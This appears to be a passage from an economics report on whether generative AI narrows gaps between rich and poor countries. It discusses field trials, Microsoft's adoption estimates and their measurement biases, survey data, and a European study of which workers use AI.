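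Both explanations could matter for AI. Saving an hour of work is worth less where wages are low, although a free chatbot may still be worth using. The mix of industries probably matters more, because a country with few programmers will send few coding messages even if each programmer uses AI as much as one in Singapore. The possible reasons OpenAI lists for the gaps it reports between countries include industry mix, education, internet access and language.

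If a country's AI use is low because few people work in offices, it should rise as office work grows, and training people to use chatbots would change little in the meantime. If accountants in one country use AI much less than accountants in another, the more likely causes are skills, cost or the way their firms work. National averages don't show which case applies, so researchers have to compare people who do the same job in different countries.

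## The case that AI supplies the skills that poorer countries lack

If poorer countries benefit less from technology because they have too few skilled people, a technology that does skilled work could help them most. Steam engines and early computers needed trained operators, but a chatbot takes questions in ordinary language and can translate a manual, explain it and suggest what to do next. On the most hopeful view, AI can therefore substitute for some of the absorptive capacity that a country lacks.

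The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* makes the fullest case that AI can supply skills poorer countries lack. Training a doctor takes almost a decade, and expanding a country's professional workforce takes a generation to show full results. AI can take over some of a specialist's tasks much sooner. With an AI tool, a junior farm adviser could identify pests and interpret soil tests, work that used to require a trained agronomist. The Bank also argues that a technology brings the largest gains where what it supplies is scarcest. It concludes that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

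The argument from scarcity also implies that where electricity, credit or roads are scarcer than expertise, the expertise AI adds will achieve little by itself. A farmer who learns which fertiliser her soil needs, for example, gains nothing if no shop nearby sells it.

In Nelson and Phelps's model, if the frontier grows by 2% a year, a country that closes 2% of its gap each year settles at 50% of the frontier level, and a better-schooled country that closes 8% settles at 80%. If AI did some of the work of schooling and added four percentage points to both catch-up rates, the countries would settle at 75% and 86%. The less-schooled country's lag would fall from 35 years to 14, and the other's from 11 to 8.

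If AI helps only people who are already well educated, the better-schooled country would rise to 86% while the less-schooled one stayed at 50%. AI could also speed up the frontier. If the frontier grew by 6% a year instead of 2%, the less-schooled country would be back at 50% even with AI's help, and the better-schooled one would fall to 67%. So the hopeful view holds only if AI raises the rate at which poorer countries catch up by more than it speeds up the leaders.

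### Leapfrogging

Poor countries have sometimes skipped a stage that rich ones went through. Many people in Africa and South Asia got a mobile phone without ever having a landline. In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone. Customers pay in and withdraw cash at small shops, so they don't need a bank account or a nearby branch. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of Kenyan households.

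In 1993, Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon published a theory of how lagging countries overtake leading ones. In their model, the leading country has long experience with an old technology, which makes its workers productive and their wages high. A new technology then arrives that is at first less productive than the old one is for experienced workers, so producers in the leading country would lose money by switching. Producers in a poorer country pay lower wages and have less experience with the old technology to give up, so the new one is worth using for them. They improve with practice, and if the technology has enough room to improve, their country moves ahead.

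Leapfrogging can happen only if the wage gap is large and experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one. M-Pesa fits these conditions fairly well, since most Americans already had bank accounts and cards that worked. Generative AI fits them badly because it runs on computers and networks that rich countries already have, and experience with those is useful. It is also already good enough for firms in rich countries to want it, and their high wages give them more reason to save labour.

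Latecomers have also seldom overtaken the leaders in past technologies. In Comin and Hobijn's study of industrial economies, rich countries led in nearly every technology and latecomers rarely passed them outside steel, though the data end before M-Pesa launched. Even mobile phones, the standard example of leapfrogging, have put few poor countries ahead of rich ones. The World Bank reports that 63% of adults in low-income countries owned one in 2024, compared with 95% in high-income countries.

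M-Pesa is also a weak precedent for AI because it is so easy to use. People send money by choosing from a menu and typing in an amount, whereas someone who asks an AI for business advice has to decide whether to follow it.

### Who gains from AI's help

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina to test whether AI makes up for missing skills. Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information, and had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Only a randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Good answers earned gift cards worth up to about $18.

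Without an AI assistant, people who had completed more than half of a university or other postsecondary course outscored those with less education by 0.548 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. With the assistant, the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.139. Scores rose in both groups, by 1.242 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.834 for the more educated.

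Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The assistant had mostly improved what people could do while they were using it, but less-educated people also learned something. Those who had used it did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, though they were still 0.200 standard deviations behind the more educated people who had used it. Participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even if they put in little effort of their own, but they did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked at the problem.

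This is the most direct evidence for the hopeful view, because it compares people with different amounts of schooling on the same task. But every participant was using a personal computer and had finished high school, so even the less-educated group was well educated by the standards of the poorest countries.

Most other studies compare stronger and weaker workers in the same occupation. The table gives four results that Cruces and colleagues cite.

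| Work | People | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents, by 30–34% |
| Management consulting | 758 consultants | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | Weaker performers, by 43% against 17% |
| Professional writing | 444 graduates | Quality up by 0.45 standard deviations | Weaker performers |
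| Programming | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |

The customer-support study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues is especially relevant because most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. It did so in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations, so newcomers benefited from what the best agents did, while the most experienced agents gained little.

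A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 640 small-business owners either a standard business guide or a GPT-4-based AI adviser they could consult on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. In working-paper versions of the study, owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15% to 20%, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8% to 10%. The World Bank attributes the difference to the stronger owners choosing and applying the advice better.

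AI could also teach people skills they keep. In a randomised trial in Ghana, pupils had two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message. According to the World Bank, they gained nearly an extra year's worth of learning over eight months, at about $5 each. The sessions came on top of normal lessons, and Rori's lessons are scripted, so some of the gain may come from extra practice rather than AI. An extra year of learning is also a smaller gain where pupils usually learn little in a year.

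In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week programme in which secondary-school pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of pupils outside the programme. Pupils at all levels benefited, but those who started out ahead gained more. AI tutoring may therefore raise skills in poor countries while widening the gaps between pupils there.

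### Why the results differ

The Kenyan owners had to judge advice that was hard to check. Support agents answer similar questions every day, and customers soon complain if an answer doesn't work. By contrast, an owner with falling sales might be told to cut prices, advertise or stock something new. Each suits some businesses, but she could take months to find out whether it suits hers. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, AI can explain outside knowledge and help her apply it, but she still has to recognise which of it is valuable.

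How open-ended the task is matters for the same reason. The Argentine problem had no single correct answer, but participants had all the information they needed. The assistant could do much of the analysis and writing, so education made less difference. In the chat logs, better-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better, which may explain why education still made some difference.

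This doesn't explain every result. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones, unlike in the trials in the table. The study used records of developers' work rather than an experiment, so experienced developers may have used AI differently or for more suitable projects. Programming also involves small, well-defined tasks, where a novice can copy a suggestion and see if it runs, and design decisions that take experience to judge.

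The Kenyan trial used a model that is several generations old. Newer models probably give better advice, which should reduce the harm from following it uncritically. But owners still have to describe their businesses accurately and decide what they can afford to try, so better models may not remove the advantage of stronger owners.

AI also has to work in a language the user knows well. The Argentine participants worked in Spanish and the pupils in Ghana and Nigeria worked in English, and both languages have huge amounts of text for training models. The World Bank cites research from 2025 showing that even the largest models did far worse in African languages than in English or French. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be smaller now. But developers still concentrate on English. The think tank Brookings (2026) reports that in 2025 English accounted for 88% of the models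 labelled by language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

Developers can adapt a model to a neglected language. The Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health adapted an open model from Meta to answer new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili. It uses the model in PROMPTS, a messaging service with more than 3 million enrolled users. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often. The trial tested the whole service, so it does not show how much the AI contributed.

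Even if AI narrows the differences between workers within a country, it may not narrow those between countries. People in rich countries have the same tools, and usually more money, better data and better-run firms to use them with. None of these trials measures whether poorer countries gain more than richer ones.

### Small AI

The World Bank thinks most developing countries should concentrate on what it calls "small AI", meaning cheap tools, often built for one task, that work where electricity, internet access and devices are scarce. Some use models small enough to run on a phone without a connection. Others, such as Rori, use a large model in a data centre, which people reach by text message or an ordinary voice call.

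Small models have also become much more capable. In 2022, matching the first version of ChatGPT took a model with 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a phone, could match it.

A narrow tool requires less judgement from its user. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed crop disease from photos of leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers, the government advisers who visit farms. Cough Against TB, an Indian app, analyses the sound of a person's cough and correctly flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis. A laboratory test then confirms the result. Developers can check such a tool before anyone relies on it, which is much harder with a chatbot that may be asked anything. A few developers and testers then supply part of the skill that millions of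 users would otherwise need.

Those developers need to know the places where people will use their tools. One tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Adapting tools takes local data and skilled people, which are often scarce. The owner of a six-person software firm in San Salvador told the World Bank that his main difficulty was finding people who understood what AI could and could not do for a given task.

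The market may not supply these tools either, because the people who would benefit most are often unable to pay for them. Governments and charities could pay instead, but they have little evidence on what works. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

Electricity, devices and data are still too scarce or expensive for many people. The table shows the gap between the richest and poorest countries in World Bank figures, which are for 2023 or 2024 where the Bank gives a date.

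| Measure | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | Under 50% | Nearly all |
| People who use the internet | About 25% | 93% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 60% | About 4% |
| Price of a basic fixed broadband subscription, as a share of monthly income | 29% | About 1% |

About three quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts. About 900 million people in the region are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026).

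Small AI gets around some of these limits. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers don't need a smartphone, an internet connection or the ability to read. Literacy is a serious barrier in a region where 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. But callers still need a phone, and more than a third of adults in low-income countries don't own one. Lower taxes can help. In Kenya, mobile phone purchases more than tripled after the government removed a 16% sales tax on them.

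The World Bank expects schooling and good management to remain necessary. It says that firms benefit from AI only when they have the managerial practices, routines and absorptive capacity to use it, and that a farmer must know her own land well enough to judge an app's advice. *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank's announcement of the report, makes the promise of a century's progress in a decade conditional on governments closing gaps in power, connectivity, institutions and skills. This position is more cautious than the claim that AI can replace absorptive capacity, and it fits the trials better. AI can ease a shortage of specialists, but people with too little education to judge its advice may gain little from it, or even end up worse off.

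## How far countries differ in generative AI use, and whether the gap is closing

Microsoft estimates that 73% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Its latest figure for Cambodia, from the quarter before, is under 6%. Few other sources cover both countries. The OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, rely on surveys of people and firms, mostly in richer countries. AI companies publish figures on their own customers. These sources differ on how many people use AI, and sometimes on which countries use it most.

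### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft's September 2026 release covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft can't observe this directly, so it starts from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share data. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the formula:

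share of people using AI = share of Windows users who use AI × access to computers × adjustment for phones

For the first term, Microsoft looks at people who are active for at least 90 minutes a month and checks whether they visited an AI service. One visit to any of 19 services is enough, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). In some countries, particularly in Europe, few users share their data, so Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the world average. If users share data at half the average rate, the country's figure gets half the weight.

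The second term is based on the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person. Microsoft rescales it so that the worst-equipped country gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1.

The adjustment for phones uses web traffic. Suppose the first two terms imply that 10% of people use AI on a computer, and the country's phones generate twice as much traffic as its computers. Microsoft assumes that twice as many people, 20%, use AI on a phone. It adds the two figures and subtracts 2% (10% × 20%) for people who do both, which gives 28%.

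This method favours rich countries because it multiplies by the number of computers. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person, but the formula itself produces some of that correlation. The method could miss many users in countries where people own phones but few computers, if those people use AI more than their general web traffic suggests. Mixing in the world average also makes European countries look more alike than they are. For much of Africa, Microsoft has too little data for separate country estimates and assigns regional averages, so Nigeria and 11 other West African countries have the same figure.

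Bick and colleagues' survey found that 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, almost twice Microsoft's estimate of 33%. But both figures had grown by about a quarter since the first half of 2025. At least for the United States, then, Microsoft's estimates seem to be a much better guide to growth than to the level of use.

The figures up to the first quarter of 2026 in the table below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from two news reports on Microsoft's September release, one by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) and one by China's ITHome, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" is Microsoft's term for wealthy industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and "Global South" is its term for developing countries. The ratios are calculated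 from the rounded percentages.

| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI (%) | H1 2025 | H2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 41.7 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| France | 40.9 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Norway | 45.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| United Kingdom | 36.4 | 38.9 | 42.2 | 43.7 |
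| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Japan | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| India | 14.2 | 15.7 | 17.6 | – |
| China | 15.4 | 16.3 | 16.4 | – |
| Thailand | 9.1 | 10.7 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Nigeria (regional average) | 8.7 | 9.3 | 10.1 | – |
| Kenya | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 | – |
| Cambodia | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 | – |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
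| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Gap, North minus South (points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Ratio, North to South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

China's figure is among the least reliable. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data from Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. The 19 services include DeepSeek and Baidu's and Alibaba's chatbots, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. According to AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, official Chinese statistics put use in 2025 at about 36.5% of the population, more than double Microsoft's estimate.

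Microsoft's figure for the United States is also only about half of what a survey finds, so Microsoft's data may be less wrong about how China compares with the United States than about the level of use in China. But the Chinese statistic is a share of the whole population, including children and the elderly. The share among working-age people would be higher, and perhaps close to the US survey's figure.

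### What AI companies count

Anthropic's index divides a country's share of all use of Claude, its chatbot, by the country's share of working-age people. A country with 1% of the people and 2% of the use scores 2. In Anthropic's report of September 2025, Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6 and India 0.27.

By this index, Singapore used AI 17 times as much per person as India, but Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI in the first half of 2025 was only four times as large in Singapore as in India. One reason for the difference is that Microsoft counts users while Anthropic counts conversations, so a programmer who uses Claude all day adds far more to the index than someone who asks it one question a month. Claude is also especially popular with programmers, and has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the index can't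 be used to compare China with other countries.

OpenAI's country figures describe how much its users do with ChatGPT, not what share of people use it.

### What surveys count

Surveys reach people whatever device or chatbot they use, but their results in Europe vary widely with the question asked. In Eurostat's 2025 surveys, about 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. About 15% had used it for work, and 20% of enterprises used some form of AI.

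The 15% figure for use at work is a share of everyone surveyed, including students and pensioners. If two thirds of them have jobs, it is equivalent to about 22% of workers. Bick and colleagues found that 41% of American workers used AI at work at the end of 2025. Americans would therefore be about twice as likely to use it at work, rather than almost three times as likely, as a direct comparison with the 15% suggests.

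The enterprise figure counts organisations with at least ten employees, and it covers more than generative AI. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) lists text analysis, language generation and workflow automation among the most common kinds. A firm counts the same whether one department uses AI or all of them do. If employees use a free chatbot without telling their manager, the firm may answer that it doesn't use AI. The US Census Bureau's figure for American firms, about 18% in late 2025, looks similar to Europe's, but it includes the smallest firms, which use AI least. Counting only firms with ten or more employees would probably raise it.

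The OECD's *Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026*, which combines surveys from member countries, finds that 37% of individuals used generative AI in 2025 and that 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI, as Gibson reports in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Many OECD members are also in Eurostat's surveys, so the 20% does not independently confirm Eurostat's matching figure. Most OECD members are rich, so the outlook provides little evidence about the gap between rich and poor countries.

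The age range covered also affects measured use. Across the OECD, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. Eurostat counts people up to 74, while Microsoft stops at 64, as do Bick and colleagues. A country with an older population will also have a lower average, even if use at each age is the same as elsewhere.

Eurostat's country figures cast doubt on Microsoft's ranking within Europe. Microsoft puts Denmark and Italy almost level, at 28.7% and 27.8% in the second half of 2025. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, about 48% of Danes had used generative AI, compared with about 20% of Italians. The two sources' age ranges differ far too little to explain this discrepancy. Microsoft mixes the world average into its estimates, which may partly explain it. Where a good survey exists, it is the better source for comparing two countries.

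### Points and ratios

Of these sources, only Microsoft has repeatedly estimated the share of people who use AI in both rich and poor countries. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", states that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South during the second half of 2025. That is true in percentage points, since the share of people using AI rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South. But relative to its starting level, the share grew at almost the same rate in both, by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

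From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the gap widened from 9.8 to 12.6 points. The ratio barely rose, from 1.75 to 1.78, which is slightly more than rounding could produce but small compared with the likely errors in the estimates. Microsoft also switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures in 2026, which could have affected the comparison.

Points and ratios can even move in opposite directions. The table compares three countries with the United States.

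| Compared with the United States | Gap, H1 2025 (points) | Gap, Q1 2026 (points) | Ratio, H1 2025 | Ratio, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.6 | 8.8 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| India | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| Kenya | 18.5 | 22.6 | 3.37 | 3.60 |

Japan is catching up with the United States whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio, while Kenya is falling behind by both measures. India is falling behind in percentage points but catching up as a ratio, because its share of users grew by 24% while the American share grew by 19% from a much higher starting point.

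The S-shaped curve explains why this is normal. Suppose the South is on the same logistic curve as the North, with speed b and ceiling K, but a few years behind. If P₁ is the share of users in the North and P₂ the share in the South, the gap between them changes each year by

b × (P₁ − P₂) × (1 − (P₁ + P₂)/K)

This is positive, so the gap widens, until the two shares add up to the ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026 they added up to 45%, and the ceiling is very probably higher, since the United Arab Emirates is already above 70%. So the gap in percentage points would be widening now even if the South were certain to catch up completely.

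The ratio of the North's usage rate to the South's is more informative. If the South were following the same adoption curve as the North, only later, this ratio should fall from the start, because the North's growth rate would slow first. Assuming everyone eventually uses AI, the North's growth implies that the South's usage should have risen from 13.1% in the first half of 2025 to 16.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft estimates that it reached 15.4%, and the shortfall would be larger if usage eventually levelled off below 100%. If these estimates are accurate, the South is not simply following the North with a delay.

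But that result depends heavily on Microsoft's estimate for China, which is doubtful. The world average implies that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people, too few to include China, so China must be in the South. It has roughly 23% of the South's working-age population, and its estimate rose by only 0.1 points in the first quarter of 2026. Without China, the South would have gone from about 12.4% to 15.1%, very close to the 15.3% that the shared curve predicts. The ratio would have fallen slightly, from 1.85 to 1.82, so the South would seem to be catching up.

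Growth has also varied widely among developing countries. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the share of users grew by 36% in Thailand, 30% in Turkey and 25% in Vietnam, compared with 20% in the North as a whole. It grew by only 11% in Morocco and 12% in Kenya. Several middle-income countries are therefore catching up with the North in relative terms, while some poorer ones are falling further behind.

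The gap appears narrower when only internet users are counted. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South have internet access. Dividing its first-quarter estimates by these shares suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. This lowers the North-South ratio from 1.79 to 1.30. The calculation is rough, since the internet figures are from 2024 and cover all ages, but it suggests that a large part of the gap reflects differences in internet access.

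The same confusion between percentage points and ratios arises in comparisons of firms by size. In 2025, 52% of OECD enterprises with at least 250 employees used AI, 2.6 times the average for all enterprises with ten or more employees. Gibson reports that the OECD expects the divide to persist, with uptake among large firms nearly 80% above the average by the end of the decade. But that would be nearly 1.8 times the average, down from 2.6, so the forecast implies that the divide will shrink considerably in relative terms.

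### Inventing AI and using it

Most of the countries that use AI most heavily do not develop leading models. According to Microsoft, only the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel had a model among the world's top 200 in 2025. Of these seven, only France and Britain were among the ten heaviest users in the second quarter of 2026. The Emirates, Singapore, Ireland and Norway all ranked above every one of the seven except France. The United States and China host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, but the United States ranked 21st for use, and China tied with Guatemala and Peru for 67th in the first quarter.

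A country evidently doesn't need to build a leading model to use AI heavily, as one would expect of a product that anyone can reach over the internet. The economist Lee (2026) argues in *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* that the countries that apply AI best will therefore gain more than those that only invent it. Ding makes a similar argument about earlier technologies.

Invention and use do appear related, though. Apart from China, all the inventors were among the top 21 of Microsoft's 147 economies for use in the first quarter. These countries are also rich and well connected, which could explain both their inventions and their high use. South Korea rose fastest among the leaders, from just behind the United States in the first half of 2025 to 7.6 points ahead a year later, partly because models became better at Korean.

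The American rank of 21st gets too much attention. The United States, Denmark, Germany and Poland were all within 0.3 points of one another in the first quarter, so a tiny error could move a country several places. The rank also conflicts with surveys. Microsoft's estimates for the five largest EU countries in the second half of 2025 were all either within a point of the American figure or far above it, which would put the EU as a whole ahead. But 56% of American adults under 65 said they used generative AI at the end of 2025, compared with Eurostat's 33% for the EU. Eurostat's figure includes people up to 74 and comes from earlier in the year, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole 23-point gap. Americans probably use AI more than Europeans on average, even if Singapore and a few other small, rich countries are ahead of both.

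## Which features of countries, firms and workers predict generative AI use

Henseke analysed a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries to separate the effect of a country's mix of jobs from how readily people in each job use AI. Interviewers met them in person, mostly in the first half of 2024. About 12% said they used AI at work, from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

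The survey question covered more than generative AI. It asked about AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, and gave ChatGPT and four other generative tools as examples. A shop assistant whose software suggests products to customers could reasonably have answered yes. The answers also don't distinguish someone who tried a chatbot once from someone who uses it all day. These faults may not matter much for ranking countries, because Henseke's country averages have a correlation of 0.87 with the share of firms using AI in Eurostat's survey. But Eurostat's definition of AI is even broader, so the correlation doesn't show that people were answering about generative AI in particular.

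### How steeply use rises with exposure

Henseke scored each occupation on occupational exposure, which is how much current AI could speed up its tasks, whether or not its workers use AI. Language models rated the tasks in an OECD survey of adult skills, and Henseke classed the top-rated fifth of jobs as highly exposed. An occupation's score is the share of its workers in those jobs. IT professionals score highest, and refuse workers and kitchen assistants score lowest. About 25% of workers in the most exposed fifth of the workforce used AI, compared with 1.5% in the least exposed fifth.

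The exposure-adoption slope measures how steeply actual use rises with exposure in a country. The invented example below has three occupations, with exposure one standard deviation below average, at the average, and one standard deviation above it.

| Share using AI (%) | Cleaners (−1) | Sales clerks (0) | Programmers (+1) | Slope (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| Country B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

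Suppose A's workers are split equally among cleaners, sales clerks and programmers, while B's are 60% cleaners, 30% sales clerks and 10% programmers. Average use is 12% in A and 3% in B. If B had A's mix of occupations, its average would rise only to 4%. B's low average therefore comes mainly from its flat slope rather than its shortage of programmers.

Henseke's method has two stages. He first estimates a slope β for each country:

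AI use = a + β × exposure + other characteristics of the worker

He then treats the 35 slopes as data and relates them to features of the countries, giving more weight to the slopes he could estimate precisely:

β = c + d × feature of the country

The slopes range from about 2 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure in Romania and Portugal to 16 in Norway. They are clearly above zero in every country except Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo.

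Countries with steep slopes also have high average use, with a correlation of 0.89. Henseke points out that the two need not go together, since raising use by five points in every occupation would raise the average without changing the slope. Doubling use in every occupation, however, would also double the slope. Growth seems to have been closer to this proportional kind, because hardly anyone in the least exposed jobs uses AI in any country. The slope helps rule out the mix of occupations as the whole explanation, but otherwise the factors that predict a steep slope will mostly be the same ones that predict high use.

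### Computers, training and income

The best predictor of a steep slope is digital intensity, the share of a country's workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time. Its correlation with the slope is 0.88, so it accounts for about 77% (0.88²) of the variation in slope between countries. Across the survey, 53% of workers used a computer that much.

Among countries with similar digital intensity, Henseke found that the slope still correlates with the share of workers who had received training in the past year (0.49) and with the average amount of abstract work, such as solving problems and making difficult decisions (0.41). It has no clear relation to the share of workers with tertiary education (−0.13) or to output per worker (0.04).

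These correlations describe only the variation that digital intensity does not explain. Training accounts for about a quarter of that variation, or 5% of the original differences between countries, so digital intensity accounts for far more of these differences than training does. The result for abstract work is less certain than the one for training. Henseke tested six characteristics, and if all six were irrelevant, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would look as strong as abstract work does.

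With only 35 countries, the results near zero are imprecise too. The estimate of 0.04 for output per worker is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. Henseke concludes that the slopes reflect differences between countries in computer use rather than in wealth. This goes too far if taken to mean that income is unimportant. Rich countries can afford more computers and have more office jobs, so comparing only countries with similar computer use removes much of income's effect.

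Digital intensity also reflects how people do their jobs. Henseke gives bookkeepers the same exposure score in every country, whether they work on paper or in a spreadsheet, but a chatbot can do much more for those who use a spreadsheet. Where many clerks still work on paper, the scores overstate their exposure, and the slope looks flat even if everyone who could benefit from AI uses it. In that case, computers would still be necessary for AI, but the flat slope would be weaker evidence about people's ability to learn a new tool.

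### Why education matters for workers but not for countries

Among workers, education clearly matters. Henseke compared about 28,000 employees with others in the same broad occupation to see whose AI use rose more steeply with exposure. The table shows how many more percentage points AI use rises per standard deviation of exposure among people with a given characteristic. For abstract tasks, influence over decisions and control over tasks, it shows the extra rise associated with one more standard deviation of that characteristic. The last column gives the correlations across countries, and an asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

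| Characteristic | Workers, each considered separately (points) | Workers, all considered together (points) | Countries, given digital intensity (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary education | 3.8* | 2.7* | −0.13 |
| Training in the past year | 4.0* | 2.7 | 0.49* |
| Abstract tasks | 3.1* | 1.9* | 0.41* |
| Say in the organisation's decisions | 2.5* | 1.6* | 0.19 |
| Control over one's own tasks | 1.7* | 0.4 | – |
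| Workplace with over 100 people | 2.4* | 1.2 | – |
| Being a man | 3.7* | 3.1* | – |
| Self-employment | – | – | −0.18 |
| Output per worker | – | – | 0.04 |

When Henseke considers all the factors together, the estimate for training is exactly as large as the one for education. He says training no longer predicts generative AI use, but its estimate differs only in being less precise, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

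One reason education can matter for workers but seem not to matter for countries is that graduates tend to work at computers, so a country with many graduates usually has high digital intensity too. Comparing countries with the same digital intensity hides any effect that education has through digital intensity.

The other reason is that the expected difference between countries is small. If graduates' slopes are 3.8 points steeper, a country where the share of graduates is 30 percentage points higher should have a slope only about 1 point steeper (0.3 × 3.8). Countries' actual slopes differ by up to 14 points, so an effect that is important for an individual can be too small to detect among 35 countries.

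By the same calculation, a 30-point difference in training corresponds to about 1 point. Training is still a notable predictor of differences between countries, which suggests that it reflects more than the skills of the people trained. Countries where employers routinely train staff may also have firms that are better at introducing new tools.

Henseke found that 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used AI. The gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations, where men led by 7.5 points after he adjusted for other differences. Education, occupation and industry did not explain the gap. It may be shrinking relative to overall use. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, Bick and colleagues found an average gap of 4 points across seven countries, about the same as Henseke's, but about a third of workers in their surveys used AI, compared with an eighth in his.

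### AI use and the tasks people do

Henseke also tested whether AI had begun to change people's jobs. Among people who worked with computers, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to take up AI.

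To deal with this, he grouped workers by country and broad occupation, and predicted each group's AI use from the occupation's exposure and how common AI was in the country. He then checked whether groups with higher predicted use reported more change, and detected no effect on either kind of task.

This is stronger evidence for removed tasks than for new ones. For removed tasks, the estimate is negative, and its margin of error excludes the 13 points from the simple comparison. For new tasks, the estimate is 10 points, the same as in the simple comparison, but its margin of error runs from −22 to 42, which is too wide to show whether AI had created new tasks by 2024. The survey questions were also about technology in general, so some of the changes people reported had nothing to do with AI.

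### Predictors outside Europe

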